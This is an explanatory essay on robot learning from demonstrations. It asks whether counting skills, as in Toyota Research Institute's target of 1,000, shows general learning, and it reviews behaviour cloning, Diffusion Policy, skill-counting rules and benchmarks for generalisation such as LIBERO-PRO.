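# Whether Learning Many Robot Skills Amounts to General Learning

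## How robots are taught skills from demonstrations

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine acquires a behaviour from data instead of from a program an engineer wrote for that behaviour. Robot makers often report their progress as a number of skills, meaning behaviours the robot can carry out on request. For example, Toyota Research Institute announced in a press release of 19 September 2023, *New Generative AI Technique Brings Researchers One Step Closer*, that it had taught its robots more than 60 dexterous skills, including pouring liquids, using tools and handling soft objects. It aimed for hundreds by the end of that year and 1,000 by the end of 2024.

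The institute also said that its staff had written no new code for any of these skills and had only supplied the robot with new data. Before that, engineers had spent many hours programming each behaviour, which often worked only in tightly controlled surroundings. In an interview that the institute quotes in *TRI is developing a new method to teach robots overnight*, the institute's chief executive, Gill Pratt, recalled that machine learning used to need millions of training cases, while a physical robot breaks down before it gets to 10,000. "Now it seems that we need dozens," he said.

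### Recording and copying

Teaching begins with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task with hand controls. For delicate jobs the institute uses haptic controls, which push back on the operator's hands when the robot's grippers touch something. Each recorded repetition is a demonstration, and according to Freethink's *Why Toyota is building a “kindergarten for robots”*, the operator usually repeats a new task for an hour or two, anywhere from a few dozen to hundreds of times.

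During a demonstration, the computer repeatedly records what the robot senses and what the operator commands. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the research paper behind the announcement, describes this set-up for a two-armed robot. The sensor data consists of images from four cameras (two facing the scene and one on each wrist), the position and orientation of both robot hands, and how far each gripper is open. The commands specify the position each hand should move to next and how wide each gripper should open. A demonstration is therefore a long list of pairs, each matching a situation with what a competent person did in it.

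Engineers then train a neural network on these pairs. They feed it the sensor readings and adjust its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until the output is close to the operator's actions. The trained network is called a policy, and it turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Training a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions is called behaviour cloning, which dates back at least to a self-steering road vehicle from 1988.

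Training measures how closely the network's output matches the operator's actions, not whether the robot beats the egg or folds the shirt. To measure success, an experimenter has to let the policy run the robot and score each attempt, called a rollout, as a success, a failure or a partial completion.

### Drift and averaging

Plain behaviour cloning tends to drift. Suppose the policy moves the gripper half a centimetre too far to the left. The operator never did that, so the next camera picture looks a little unlike anything in the recordings, the next output is a little worse, and the gripper strays further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case as a formula. Let *ε* be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in the kind of situation the expert met, and *T* the number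 of steps in the task. If a mistake had no effect on what came after it, one would expect *Tε* mistakes in a run. But a mistake at any of the *T* steps can spoil all the steps that follow, up to *T* of them, and so the expected number can grow as *T*²*ε*:

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²*ε*

Here *J* is the total cost of a run, π is the trained policy and π\* is the expert. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a task of 100 steps (ten seconds at ten commands a second) would have 0.1 expected mistakes without compounding and as many as 10 with it. For a task twice as long, the figures would be 0.2 and as many as 40.

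This is an upper limit, and many tasks forgive small errors. Still, Ross and colleagues point to problems on which the extra total error grows with the square of the task's length. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), runs the partly trained policy, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the policy reaches, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the expected total error then grows only in proportion to *T*. DAgger requires the expert to be available for repeated rounds of training.

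Averaging is a separate trouble, and it arises even if the policy never strays. Chi and colleagues illustrate it with Push-T, a test in which the robot has to push a T-shaped block onto a target. To get behind the block, the robot can go round it on the left or on the right, and human operators do both. Now train a network in the ordinary way, by minimising the squared difference between its output and the demonstrated action. Write −1 for left and +1 for right, and let half the demonstrations go each way. The average squared error of an output *a* is

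½(*a* + 1)² + ½(*a* − 1)² = *a*² + 1,

which is smallest at *a* = 0: straight ahead, into the block. Nobody demonstrated that. Roboticists call such data multimodal, meaning that it contains several distinct good answers to one and the same situation.

### Diffusion Policy

The method that Chi and colleagues proposed borrows from image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which start with random noise and clean it up, a bit at a time, until a picture appears. Diffusion Policy does this with movements. For each training step the computer takes a short sequence of actions from a demonstration and adds a random amount of noise to it. The network receives the spoiled sequence together with the sensor readings, and has to estimate the noise. In symbols, training minimises

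MSE(*ε*ᵏ, *ε*_θ(*O*, *A*⁰ + *ε*ᵏ, *k*)),

where MSE is the mean squared error, *A*⁰ the demonstrated sequence, *O* the sensor readings, *k* the noise level, *ε*ᵏ the noise added at that level (no longer an error rate) and *ε*_θ the network's estimate of it.

To act, the robot's computer begins with a sequence of pure random numbers and applies the network repeatedly:

*A*ᵏ⁻¹ = *α*(*A*ᵏ − *γ* *ε*_θ(*O*, *A*ᵏ, *k*) + fresh noise)

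Each pass subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a small amount of new noise. A fixed schedule sets that amount and the constants *α* and *γ*. After the last pass, a clean sequence of actions remains. In principle this avoids the averaging, because different random starts lead to different demonstrated answers, much as a ball dropped on a ridge rolls down one side or the other. Ten passes take about a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card.

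The policy outputs a sequence of actions because one that chose afresh at every instant could alternate between left and right and jitter in front of the block. In most of their experiments, Chi and colleagues had the network predict 16 steps ahead. The robot executed eight of them, then computed a new sequence from fresh camera pictures. Executing more steps before recomputing made it slow to react. Short sequences also seem to reduce drift. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that executing actions in such chunks makes the learned behaviour more stable, which limits errors that could otherwise compound exponentially.

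Diffusion Policy, trained on 136 demonstrations, succeeded in 95% of 20 trials on a physical version of Push-T. The two older methods that Chi and colleagues tried on the same task succeeded in 20% and 0% of trials.

The reason diffusion policies worked is less clear than it seemed in 2023. Chi and colleagues credited much of the gain to how their policy handled conflicting demonstrations, and reported that it went left and right about equally often. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, using a Push-T problem in which turning the block clockwise or anticlockwise is equally good. They trained ten standard diffusion policies and paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so that neither direction had an advantage. Each policy still turned the block mostly one way, in 97.6% of rollouts on average, and eight of the ten never turned it the other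 way in 50 attempts.

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models, with ordinary squared-error policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks, except for a few that demand high precision, such as inserting a part. The researchers also drew 64 action sequences and executed their average, which should fail badly if half the sequences go left and half go right. On Push-T, the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. Pan and colleagues attribute most of the policies' success to better network designs and the use of action sequences. For the precise tasks, they credit refinement in several steps, with each step supervised and some noise added during training.

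The success rates reported in 2023 are still valid, but the usual explanation for them is probably wrong. A policy that always turns the block clockwise still gets it to the target. The problem appears when something blocks the clockwise route, because the policy didn't retain the counterclockwise alternative from its training data.

### One skill from start to finish

One task Chi and colleagues taught a robot was using a hand-cranked egg beater. If the bowl is too close to the left arm, the robot has to push it into position. It must then pick up the beater with its right arm, place it in the bowl, grasp the crank handle and turn it at least three times.

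Without force feedback, an expert operator failed all ten attempts to demonstrate the egg-beater task. The robot pulled the handle off the beater five times, lost its grip three times, and hit its torque limit twice. With haptic controls, the same operator succeeded in all ten attempts. The team recorded 210 demonstrations and trained a policy on them. In New Atlas' *Toyota upends robot learning*, Ben Burchfiel, who managed the institute's dexterous manipulation work, described the usual process as teaching in the afternoon, training overnight, and finding a working behaviour in the morning. Running on its own, the egg-beater policy succeeded in 11 of 20 rollouts. In most of the failures, the beater started outside the range of positions in the demonstrations, or the robot missed the crank handle or let go of it.

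Teaching the next skill, such as folding a T-shirt, requires new demonstrations and a new training run, which produces a new policy. The robot arms, cameras, network design, training software and settings stay the same. The shirt-folding policy was trained on 284 demonstrations and succeeded in 75% of 20 rollouts. A policy for unrolling a dog mat, trained on 162 demonstrations, had the same success rate over 20 rollouts. Both demonstration counts are well above the "dozens" mentioned in the publicity.

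The claim of "no new code" holds up for the learning itself, but Chi and colleagues write that most of the effort for their two-armed tasks went into extending the software for steering and controlling two arms at once. That work only had to be done once, and later skills could use the same software.

In the 2023 paper's real-world experiments, learning did not carry over from one task's network to the next, which is important for the dispute over general learning. The standard network starts with untrained weights, including in the part that processes images, and each task has its own policy. Although the human operators surely got better with practice and the tools improved, the shirt-folding network gained nothing from whatever the egg-beater network had learned about grasping handles.

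The institute's researchers acknowledged the method's limits. Freethink reported that a robot shown how to empty a cup of ice into a clear sink might struggle if the sink was cluttered. Russ Tedrake, who led the institute's robotics research, expected that robots trained on enough skills would one day perform one nobody had taught them, which he called the next breakthrough.

### What became of the 1,000

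There is little public information about the target. A 2024 award profile in The Robot Report still cited more than 60 tasks and a hope of reaching 1,000 by the end of that year. The next detailed figures came in July 2025, when *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) described a collection of 532 tasks and 64,262 demonstrations made at the institute. Of these tasks, 362 came from real robots and 41 from simulation. For the other 129, people recorded the movements with handheld grippers and no robot present. Forty of the simulated tasks also appear among the real-robot tasks, so there are fewer than 500 different tasks, and how finely to divide tasks is debatable.

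In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (February 2026), Lin, Arora and colleagues used the same collection without the handheld part and reported its size as 403 tasks. They also used recordings of 924 tasks from other laboratories' robots, as the 2025 study had. Including those would bring the total above 1,000, but the institute didn't teach those skills.

Neither paper reports that the institute reached its target, and there seems to be no public announcement that it did. The papers' figures count tasks for which recordings exist, whereas the 2023 press release used "skill" to mean something the robot can do. When the institute and the robot maker Boston Dynamics showed the humanoid robot Atlas packing and sorting in August 2025, they repeated the claim that new capabilities required no new code, according to CarSifu's *AI-powered robot by Toyota Research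 and Boston Dynamics* (2025).

By then the institute had changed its way of training. The TRI LBM Team first trained a single network on about 1,700 hours of recordings from all the tasks, with a written instruction to indicate which task was wanted. Training one model on data from many tasks before adapting it to a particular one is called pretraining. For each task under test, the team then fine-tuned the network by continuing to train it on that task's demonstrations alone, at a learning rate 15 times lower, so that each adjustment to the weights was smaller. A large pretrained policy meant to serve many tasks is called a robot foundation model, and the institute calls its own a large behaviour model. The team found that a fine-tuned policy generally needs less new data than one trained from scratch, as the shirt-folding network of 2023 was.

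If a robot maker needs a full new dataset for every behaviour, it has a skill library, however many skills it adds. General learning would mean that the robot learns new behaviours from little new data by using what it learned before. The question is which description fits the robots of late 2026, and whether a growing number of skills is evidence for either.

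## What counts as one skill

Robotics has no agreed rule for where one skill ends and the next begins. A robot that can lift a mug and lift a spoon has one skill if skills are counted by verb, and two if they are counted by verb and object. Toyota Research Institute's count of 60 skills, and its target of 1,000, also depend on how skills are counted.

### Ways of dividing

The verb is the coarsest unit commonly used to count skills. *Skill-Aware Diffusion for Generalizable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) treats pouring as one skill, whatever the vessel. Its dataset covers five skills, each with three tasks that use different objects, and has 160 demonstrations per task. Counting each combination of verb and object as a separate skill would give 15 skills for the same 2,400 demonstrations.

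Counting by instruction divides skills even more finely, because an instruction can also name a second object or a destination. "Move the can near the apple" and "move the can near the sponge" count as two skills, although the verb and the moving object are the same.

One can also count the datasets or trained policies that engineers had to produce. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), a robot hand learned to grasp a connector and insert it into a socket. The researchers assembled at least six datasets for these two behaviours, each with 180 to 1,713 recorded grasps, and trained policies of several designs on them. Counting policies can also give a lower number than counting verbs, because a single network that takes written instructions may cover every verb on the list.

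A less common rule distinguishes skills by what makes a movement difficult. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) defines each basic skill by a physical condition the robot must meet. One condition is that the gripper touches the part of the object named in the instruction, such as the handle or the cap, so a firm grip on the wrong part does not count.

Researchers don't agree on whether a skill is larger or smaller than a task. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot and counted 527 skills and 160,266 tasks in the result, or about 300 tasks per skill. They used a language model to extract the behaviours from the written instructions, and most of the skills were forms of picking and placing. *RoboTacDex* (2026), a dataset for humanoid robots, has 23 skills and 19 tasks, because a single task in it can involve several skills.

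### Two counts from 2022

Two Google systems from 2022, SayCan and RT-1, show how quickly the number of instructions can grow. Both robots are now outdated, but their numbers are still worth examining.

In SayCan, a language model broke a request such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into short steps, and a robot in an office kitchen carried them out. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) lists 551 skills from seven families and 17 objects. Each skill was a short instruction such as "pick up the apple". The paper doesn't break the total down by family, but "move one object near another" could account for about half of it, because 17 objects form 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs.

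The robot used far fewer skills in the main experiments. Ahn and colleagues left out moving objects near each other and knocking them over, which they did not consider a natural part of longer tasks. They also left out opening drawers, which the robot did too unreliably. That left picking up objects, putting them down and going to places. Only picking up used a learned policy, which was the same for all objects. Putting down was a scripted movement, and a conventional route planner steered the robot to stored locations. The tests had 15 objects and five locations, which makes about 50 instructions: finding, picking up and putting down each object, and going to each location.

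The researchers included the drawers again in a separate test of 21 requests. The language model planned the right steps every time, but the robot completed 33% of the requests.

For RT-1, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *RT-1*, trained one network on about 130,000 demonstrations, which they had collected with 13 robots over 17 months. They reported more than 700 instructions and printed the breakdown:

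| Behaviour | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 337 |
| Take an object out of a receptacle and put it on the counter | 162 |
| Pick up an object | 130 |
| Put an object into a receptacle | 84 |
| Stand an object upright | 8 |
| Knock an object over | 8 |
| Open a drawer | 3 |
| Close a drawer | 3 |
| Extras for longer tasks, such as opening a jar | 9 |
| Total | 744 |

Moving one object near another accounts for 337 skills, or 45% of the total. The four largest rows, all variations on grasping and moving an object, make up 96%. The 337 skills are close to the number of ordered pairs that 19 objects form (19 × 18 = 342), and a twentieth object would add 38 more pairs. Opening and closing drawers adds only six skills, although pulling a drawer involves a different kind of contact than carrying a can.

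Brohan and colleagues noted that researchers define "task" inconsistently. They said they counted each instruction as a task and used "skill" for a group of instructions with the same verb. By that rule, RT-1 had eight skills and a few extras.

The paper's introduction gives a 97% success rate for over 700 instructions, but the test had only 208 tasks. Some of these must have been repeats with the objects in different places, because 35 of them involved knocking something over and the table has only eight such instructions. If the table is complete, the test covered at most 142 different instructions.

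Picking and placing also make up a large share of more recent collections. *ManiUnit* (2026) divides long household activities into 21 types of skill, and two of them, picking up and placing, account for 73.8% of the recorded segments. The wiping segments all come from a single activity. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025), 187 of the 1,000 tasks are placing tasks.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simulated benchmark whose software can in principle generate infinitely many tasks. The software takes sentence templates from descriptions of everyday human activities, fills in objects, lays out a scene and writes a goal. Formally, a task is a pair (*μ*₀, *g*), where *μ*₀ is the distribution of starting situations and *g* is a condition that is either true or false, such as "the bowl is on the plate". Changing either one makes a new task.

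For their tests, Liu and colleagues fixed 130 tasks and recorded 50 demonstrations of each. In one set of ten, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's location differs. In another set of ten, it picks up and places a different object each time. Someone counting skills by verb would count these 20 tasks as one skill. The researchers made the sets narrow to study the learning of places and objects separately from the learning of movements.

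### One robot with 6, 120 or 2,000 skills

In an invented example, one trained network controls a kitchen robot that can perform six actions (open, close, carry, push, fetch and empty) on each of 20 containers, such as jars, jugs and tubs. The robot can open or close a container with either hand, carry or push it to any of 24 places, and fetch it from or empty it at any of those places.

The robot has 6 skills if each verb counts as one, 6 × 20 = 120 if each combination of verb and object does, and 2,000 if each instruction does. Of those 2,000 instructions, 4 × 20 × 24 = 1,920 use the four verbs that take a place, and 2 × 20 × 2 = 80 are for opening and closing.

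Suppose the engineers improve the robot by either adding one more jar or teaching it to shake containers, a new movement with no choice of place or hand.

| Rule of counting | Before | With one more jar | With shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Verb | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Verb and object | 120 | 126 | 140 |
| Instruction | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,020 |

If each instruction counts as a skill, the jar adds five times as many skills as the new movement. A company that wanted to reach a target number of skills quickly would therefore add more objects like the jar rather than teach the robot new movements.

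### A formal definition that leaves the size open

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has an exact definition of a behaviour that goes on for some time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, named it an option, and it remains the most widely used formalism of its kind, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An option has three parts:

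*o* = (*I*, *π*, *β*)

*I* is the set of states in which the option may start. The policy *π* gives the probability of each action in each state while the option is running, and *β* gives the probability that the option stops in each state. For an option that opens a door, *I* contains the states in which a door is present, *π* covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and *β* becomes 1 once the door is open.

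This is more precise than a verb, since it specifies when a behaviour can begin and when it ends. But options can be any size. A single muscle twitch is an option with *β* = 1 everywhere, so it always stops after one step. Sutton and colleagues also give going to lunch and travelling to a distant city as examples. They wanted small and large actions to fit the same mathematics, and had no reason to prefer one size.

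Two options, *a* and *b*, can also be joined into a new option, *ab*, in which the robot does *a* until it stops and then does *b*. (If *a* ends in a state where *b* cannot start, the robot leaves *b* out.) Ten options therefore give 100 sequences of two and 1,000 sequences of three. Options can also be merged. For example, "open the jar" and "open the drawer" can become one option that may start in front of either and opens whichever is there. The merged option satisfies the definition as well as its two parts do, so the same robot can have one option or thousands.

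Recorded demonstrations may not be enough to settle what counts as one skill. In *Learning Parameterized Skills from Demonstration Data*, Gupta had a network divide demonstrations into skills with adjustable settings. For example, one slicing skill, with three numbers to adapt it to the fruit and the kitchen, would replace a separate skill for every fruit. Without further constraints, training often put all the demonstrations into a single skill. The settings could also change at every time step, so that no skill lasted long enough to be useful.

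A single skill matched the demonstrated actions as closely as several skills did, because the tasks looked so different on camera that one skill could do different things in different scenes. Gupta therefore added constraints, such as compressing the camera images before they reached the part of the network that chooses actions. The number of skills such a procedure produces depends partly on the researcher's constraints.

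### A second jar and a heavier jug

Suppose a robot has learned to unscrew the lid of a jam jar, and someone hands it a jar that closes with a metal clip. Counting skills by verb makes this the same skill, because both tasks are called "open". Counting by verb and object makes it a new skill, but it does the same for opening another jam jar with a different label, if the instructions mention labels. Counting by physical condition is more sensible, because the robot has to push a clip but twist a screw lid, and the label doesn't affect how its hand must move.

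When a robot pours from a heavier jug, the instruction can be the same word for word, and the camera pictures can be the same until the robot lifts the jug. The egg-beating policy had no direct measurement of weight, so a pouring policy with the same inputs would have to detect a heavy jug from a sagging arm or a slipping handle. If all the demonstrations used a light jug, none of them would show what to do next. If skills are counted by instruction, pouring from either jug is the same skill, but moving a can near an apple and moving it near a sponge are two skills, even though the movements are almost the same.

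An experiment could decide such cases. If the old policy can open the new jar without new demonstrations, the two jars belong to one skill; otherwise, the new jar needs a skill of its own. This is roughly how counting skills by dataset works, but it gives a worse learner a higher count. If one robot learns on a single jar and can then open twenty kinds, while another needs a new dataset for each kind, the first has one jar-opening skill and the second has twenty.

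### Habits and many-sided abilities

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a distinction that helps with the jug. A disposition is a tendency or ability that shows itself when the conditions are right. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle called a disposition single-track if it shows itself in nearly the same way every time, as brittleness does when glass shatters under a blow. He contrasted these with dispositions whose exercises are "indefinitely heterogeneous" (quoted in *Ryle and Behaviorism*, 2012).

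A policy that can beat eggs only when the beater starts within the range of positions in its training recordings has something close to a single-track disposition, meaning an ability to do one thing in one kind of situation. A cook who can pour tilts a full jug slowly, steadies a heavy one with the other hand, and uses a ladle if the pot is too big to lift. A list that counts each of these abilities as one skill treats them as equal, although the cook's covers a wider range of situations.

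The distinction concerns what someone or something can do, not how the ability came about. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, compares a many-track disposition to a bank balance. The balance stands for a huge system of if-thens about what the bank will pay, charge and hand out, and how the bank keeps track of them is a matter for technicians. Similarly, a robot taught thousands of behaviours separately might pour in as many different ways as one that had worked out most of its behaviours from a few examples. Someone watching both in a familiar kitchen might not be able to tell them apart.

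In another of Ryle's examples, a foreigner at his first cricket match sees who bowls, bats and keeps the score, then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is the keenness with which the players do all those jobs, not an extra job. Likewise, general learning isn't the kind of thing that could be an extra skill on a list. It would show in how little new data a robot needed to learn each skill.

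### In defence of counting

Counting skills does have merits. Sixty behaviours involving liquids, tools and soft objects are evidence of breadth that a single polished demonstration can't provide. A public target also gives engineers a reason to try new materials and kinds of contact, as long as the counting rule is coarse enough that handling a different jar doesn't count as a new skill. And any general learner will have to practise many tasks, so we would expect a long list of skills from a general learner as well as from a skill library.

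Some experimental evidence supports training on a variety of tasks. Brohan and colleagues removed the quarter of RT-1's tasks that had the fewest demonstrations, which left 97% of the data. Overall success in tests with new instructions, distracting objects and unfamiliar backgrounds fell from 73% to 54%. When they kept all the tasks but only 51% of the data, success fell to 50%. Removing a quarter of the tasks therefore lowered success nearly as much as removing half the data, and they concluded that diversity matters more than quantity.

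In the separate results, training on fewer tasks lowered success among distracting objects from 83% to 42%, but lowered success on new instructions only from 76% to 67%, a difference of about two instructions out of 21. Halving the data lowered success on new instructions to 52%. In this experiment, the variety of tasks helped the robot cope with clutter more than it helped it do new things. The experiment is also evidence about what to train on, and the number of skills reported for a good training set can still be misleading.

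### What to publish with a count

A skill count is informative if the robot maker also explains how it separates one skill from another, so that readers can tell whether 700 skills are 700 movements or eight movements with many objects. The maker should also report the number of demonstrations each skill took, preferably in the order the robot learned the skills. If the hundredth skill took as many demonstrations as the first and was no harder, the earlier skills probably did little to help the robot learn it.

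A list of skills should also include each skill's success rate and the number of rollouts used to measure it. Without success rates, SayCan's drawer skills would look the same on the list whether the robot completed 33% of the requests or all of them.

Finally, the test conditions have to be public. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, publishes a list of its 48 test scenes, the procedure for setting starting positions, and the physical criteria for success. It also sorts the scenes into three levels by what they demand of the robot, with a warning that these levels do not measure difficulty.

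A useful announcement about the invented kitchen robot might report that it was trained on six verbs and 20 containers, with 75 demonstrations for each of the 120 combinations, and that it succeeded in 81% of 600 rollouts on a familiar counter with the containers in new positions. The announcement would also state that nobody had yet tried the robot on a container it hadn't been trained with.

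## What counts as generalisation, and how robots are tested for it

A policy generalises if it still works when the situation differs from its training data, a difference roboticists call a distribution shift. Every test of generalisation includes such a shift. Moving a carrot ten centimetres to the left is a much smaller change than asking the robot to grate it, but people use the word "generalisation" for handling either one.

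By generalisation, robot companies usually mean that a robot can work in new surroundings. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which introduced one of the company's robot foundation models, describes it as doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. Brett Adcock (2026), the founder of the humanoid-robot maker Figure, described it as "doing work in unseen places". Under either definition, a robot can generalise while performing only the tasks it was taught.

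### Seven changes to one kitchen task

Suppose a robot has learned from 50 demonstrations to put a carrot on a plate. In all of them, the same carrot lay on the same counter, to the left of the sink.

The smallest change is to put the object in a new position. If the carrot lies further back or points the other way, the arm has to take a different path, but it makes the same kind of movement.

A new object also changes the grip. A courgette is thicker than a carrot, so the gripper has to open wider, and a potato may roll away when the gripper touches it.

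A new place could be, for example, another kitchen with different light and a counter of a different colour and perhaps a different height. The colour shouldn't affect how the arm moves, but the height does.

A new instruction can reword a familiar task, such as "put the orange vegetable on the plate" instead of "put the carrot on the plate". It can also set a new goal for familiar movements, such as putting the carrot in the sink.

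A new motion is one that no demonstration contains, such as rolling the carrot across the counter.

A new task, such as grating the carrot into a bowl, requires the robot to do several new things at once. It has to hold a grater, press the carrot against it, repeat the stroke and recognise when the job is finished.

Finally, earlier training may help a robot learn further tasks faster. To test this, someone does show the robot how to grate this time, and we count the demonstrations it needs. If an untrained robot needs 100 and the robot already trained on carrots needs 20, the earlier training has made grating easier to learn.

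The first six changes concern what a finished policy can do, while the seventh concerns how much data it takes to train the next policy. A robot could handle new positions, objects, kitchens and instructions and still need a complete new dataset to learn grating. Such a robot would have a skill library with very robust entries. General learning, as defined earlier, is the seventh item, and success at the other six is at most indirect evidence for it.

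The order is only approximate. A policy can cope with a strange kitchen and still fail when the carrot lies in an unusual spot.

### Images, instructions and movements

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort such changes more exactly. They define a task by its starting situations and its condition for success, as LIBERO does, and also by its written instruction. They begin with a base task, change one thing about it, and ask which of the policy's inputs and outputs the change affects:

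- A change is visual if the robot's first camera images come from a different distribution.
- It is semantic if the instruction is different.
- It is behavioural if an expert would act differently.

A change can belong to more than one kind, which gives seven combinations. "Put the carrot on the plate" can illustrate them all:

| Change | Images | Instruction | Expert's movements |
|---|---|---|---|
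| The sink has another colour | Changed | Same | Same |
| The instruction says "the orange object" | Same | Changed | Same |
| The carrot is heavier than it looks | Same | Same | Changed |
| The carrot lies somewhere else | Changed | Same | Changed |
| The carrot should go in the sink | Same | Changed | Changed |
| A green plate replaces a white one, and the instruction names the new colour | Changed | Changed | Same |
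| A courgette replaces the carrot | Changed | Changed | Changed |

Within these seven categories, Gao and colleagues distinguish 22 axes, or groups of similar changes. Four purely visual axes cover the scene, the task's objects, the camera's viewpoint, and general image changes such as lighting. Five are purely semantic, from simple rephrasing to references that require general knowledge, such as the colour of tennis balls. The heavy jug that looks like a light one belongs to a purely behavioural axis for an object's hidden properties.

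The behavioural label covers changes as small as moving the carrot a few centimetres and as large as asking the robot to rotate it, although only the second requires a motion that the demonstrations lack. The taxonomy also covers only single changes to short tasks, so grating the carrot, which changes too much at once, fits no axis. No axis measures how quickly a robot learns, so a robot that passed on all 22 might still need 100 demonstrations to learn to grate.

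### Building a test from the taxonomy

Gao and colleagues built a test around a toy sink from Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. They chose four base tasks: putting a carrot on a plate, putting a knife on a plate, turning a pot upright and putting a plate in the sink. They made 55 altered versions of these tasks, covering 13 of the 22 axes. For example, they changed the colour of the sink, moved the camera, raised the surface, misspelled the instruction and replaced the object.

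The researchers tested three policies: OpenVLA, MiniVLA and a third party's reconstruction of π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence. All three are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks trained on images and text and then trained further to output robot actions. The researchers first trained each policy on Bridge V2. They then recorded 10 or 50 demonstrations of each base task at their own copy of the sink and continued training on these together with the Bridge V2 data. Without this second step, a policy might fail because of some unintended difference between the copy and the original sink.

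Each model had five attempts at each of the 59 conditions, for a total of 885 rollouts across all models. The models performed poorly on most axes. They did better with purely visual changes, except for a moved camera, than with changes that required different movements. They were also weak on most semantic changes, which is surprising for policies built on language models. Gao and colleagues suggest that other measures may be needed, such as improving the written descriptions of the robot data.

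More varied robot data helped with some changes. Training OpenVLA on the much larger Open X-Embodiment collection instead of Bridge V2 alone raised its average success on changes to both images and movements from 22% to 48%. But it did not improve significantly on its weakest axes, including new viewpoints and objects of a different shape. With a larger language model, success on semantic changes rose from 18% to 35%, but a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten even if size made no difference.

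Success on one visual axis predicted success on another, with an average correlation of 0.84 across models. The correlation among the semantic axes was −0.07, so a model that could follow rephrased instructions was no more likely to follow one that referred to "the object in the sink". The correlation between axes from different categories was 0.02. These figures come from a handful of models and are rough, but they suggest that a company can't demonstrate one kind of generalisation and assume the others.

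A second case study used two-armed robots, longer tasks such as folding a dress, and thousands of hours of private demonstrations. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind model from 2025, consistently did better than a diffusion policy and a version of π0. It could also follow an instruction translated into another language, which the other two almost entirely failed to do. Three of the paper's six authors work at Google DeepMind.

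Newer models seem to be better at understanding instructions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested Physical Intelligence's later model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each test the robot had to follow three to six instructions in sequence, such as tidying objects or cleaning up a spill. The model did much better than the company's two previous ones. It also improved on deliberately odd requests, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" or a request for something to eat soup with. Adding a second network, which generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, further improved results on these odd requests.

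These requests fall under Gao and colleagues' semantic axes, where the older open models did badly. However, nobody has published scores for the older and newer models on the same test, and Physical Intelligence designed its own comparison. Ai and colleagues also had the model attempt tasks missing from its training data. Success at these would support a stronger claim than following odd instructions does.

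### Tests for memorised behaviour

A policy can score well while using little information about the scene if the test resembles the training. The simulated benchmark LIBERO has this problem. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually test models on the same tasks they trained them on. The instruction, surroundings, objects and condition for success stay the same, and only the starting positions differ, by amounts that are hard to see.

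In the carrot example, the carrot would always lie within a finger's width of the same spot. A policy that had only learned to reach for that spot would nearly always succeed.

Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the benchmark in five ways. They altered the colour, texture or size of objects, moved objects to new places, reworded instructions, set new goals with new combinations of objects, and varied the background and lighting. Every altered task remained physically possible. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task.

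All three models succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard benchmark. On the altered one, success fell as low as 0%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. The worst results came mainly from moving the objects or changing the task. In one set of tasks with moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. The effects of changing colours, wording and backgrounds were more mixed and varied from model to model.

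Success also depended on how far an object was from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 always failed when the distance exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5 could still succeed up to about 0.4 units.

The low scores alone don't prove that the models had memorised anything. A policy that watches the carrot carefully might still fail if its demonstrations never covered the far end of the counter. Zhou and colleagues have better evidence from watching what the robot did:

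- When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot followed the instruction to pick up the dressing by grasping the soup.
- When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on air where the bottle usually stood.
- When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot picked up the dressing anyway.

A model that ignores its instructions will do just as well when someone rewords them, so a good score on reworded instructions may not show that the model understands them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent robustness to new wording and altered objects comes from models ignoring their instructions.

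The models also failed to combine the instructions to put a bowl on the stove and to turn the stove on, though they could carry out each one separately.

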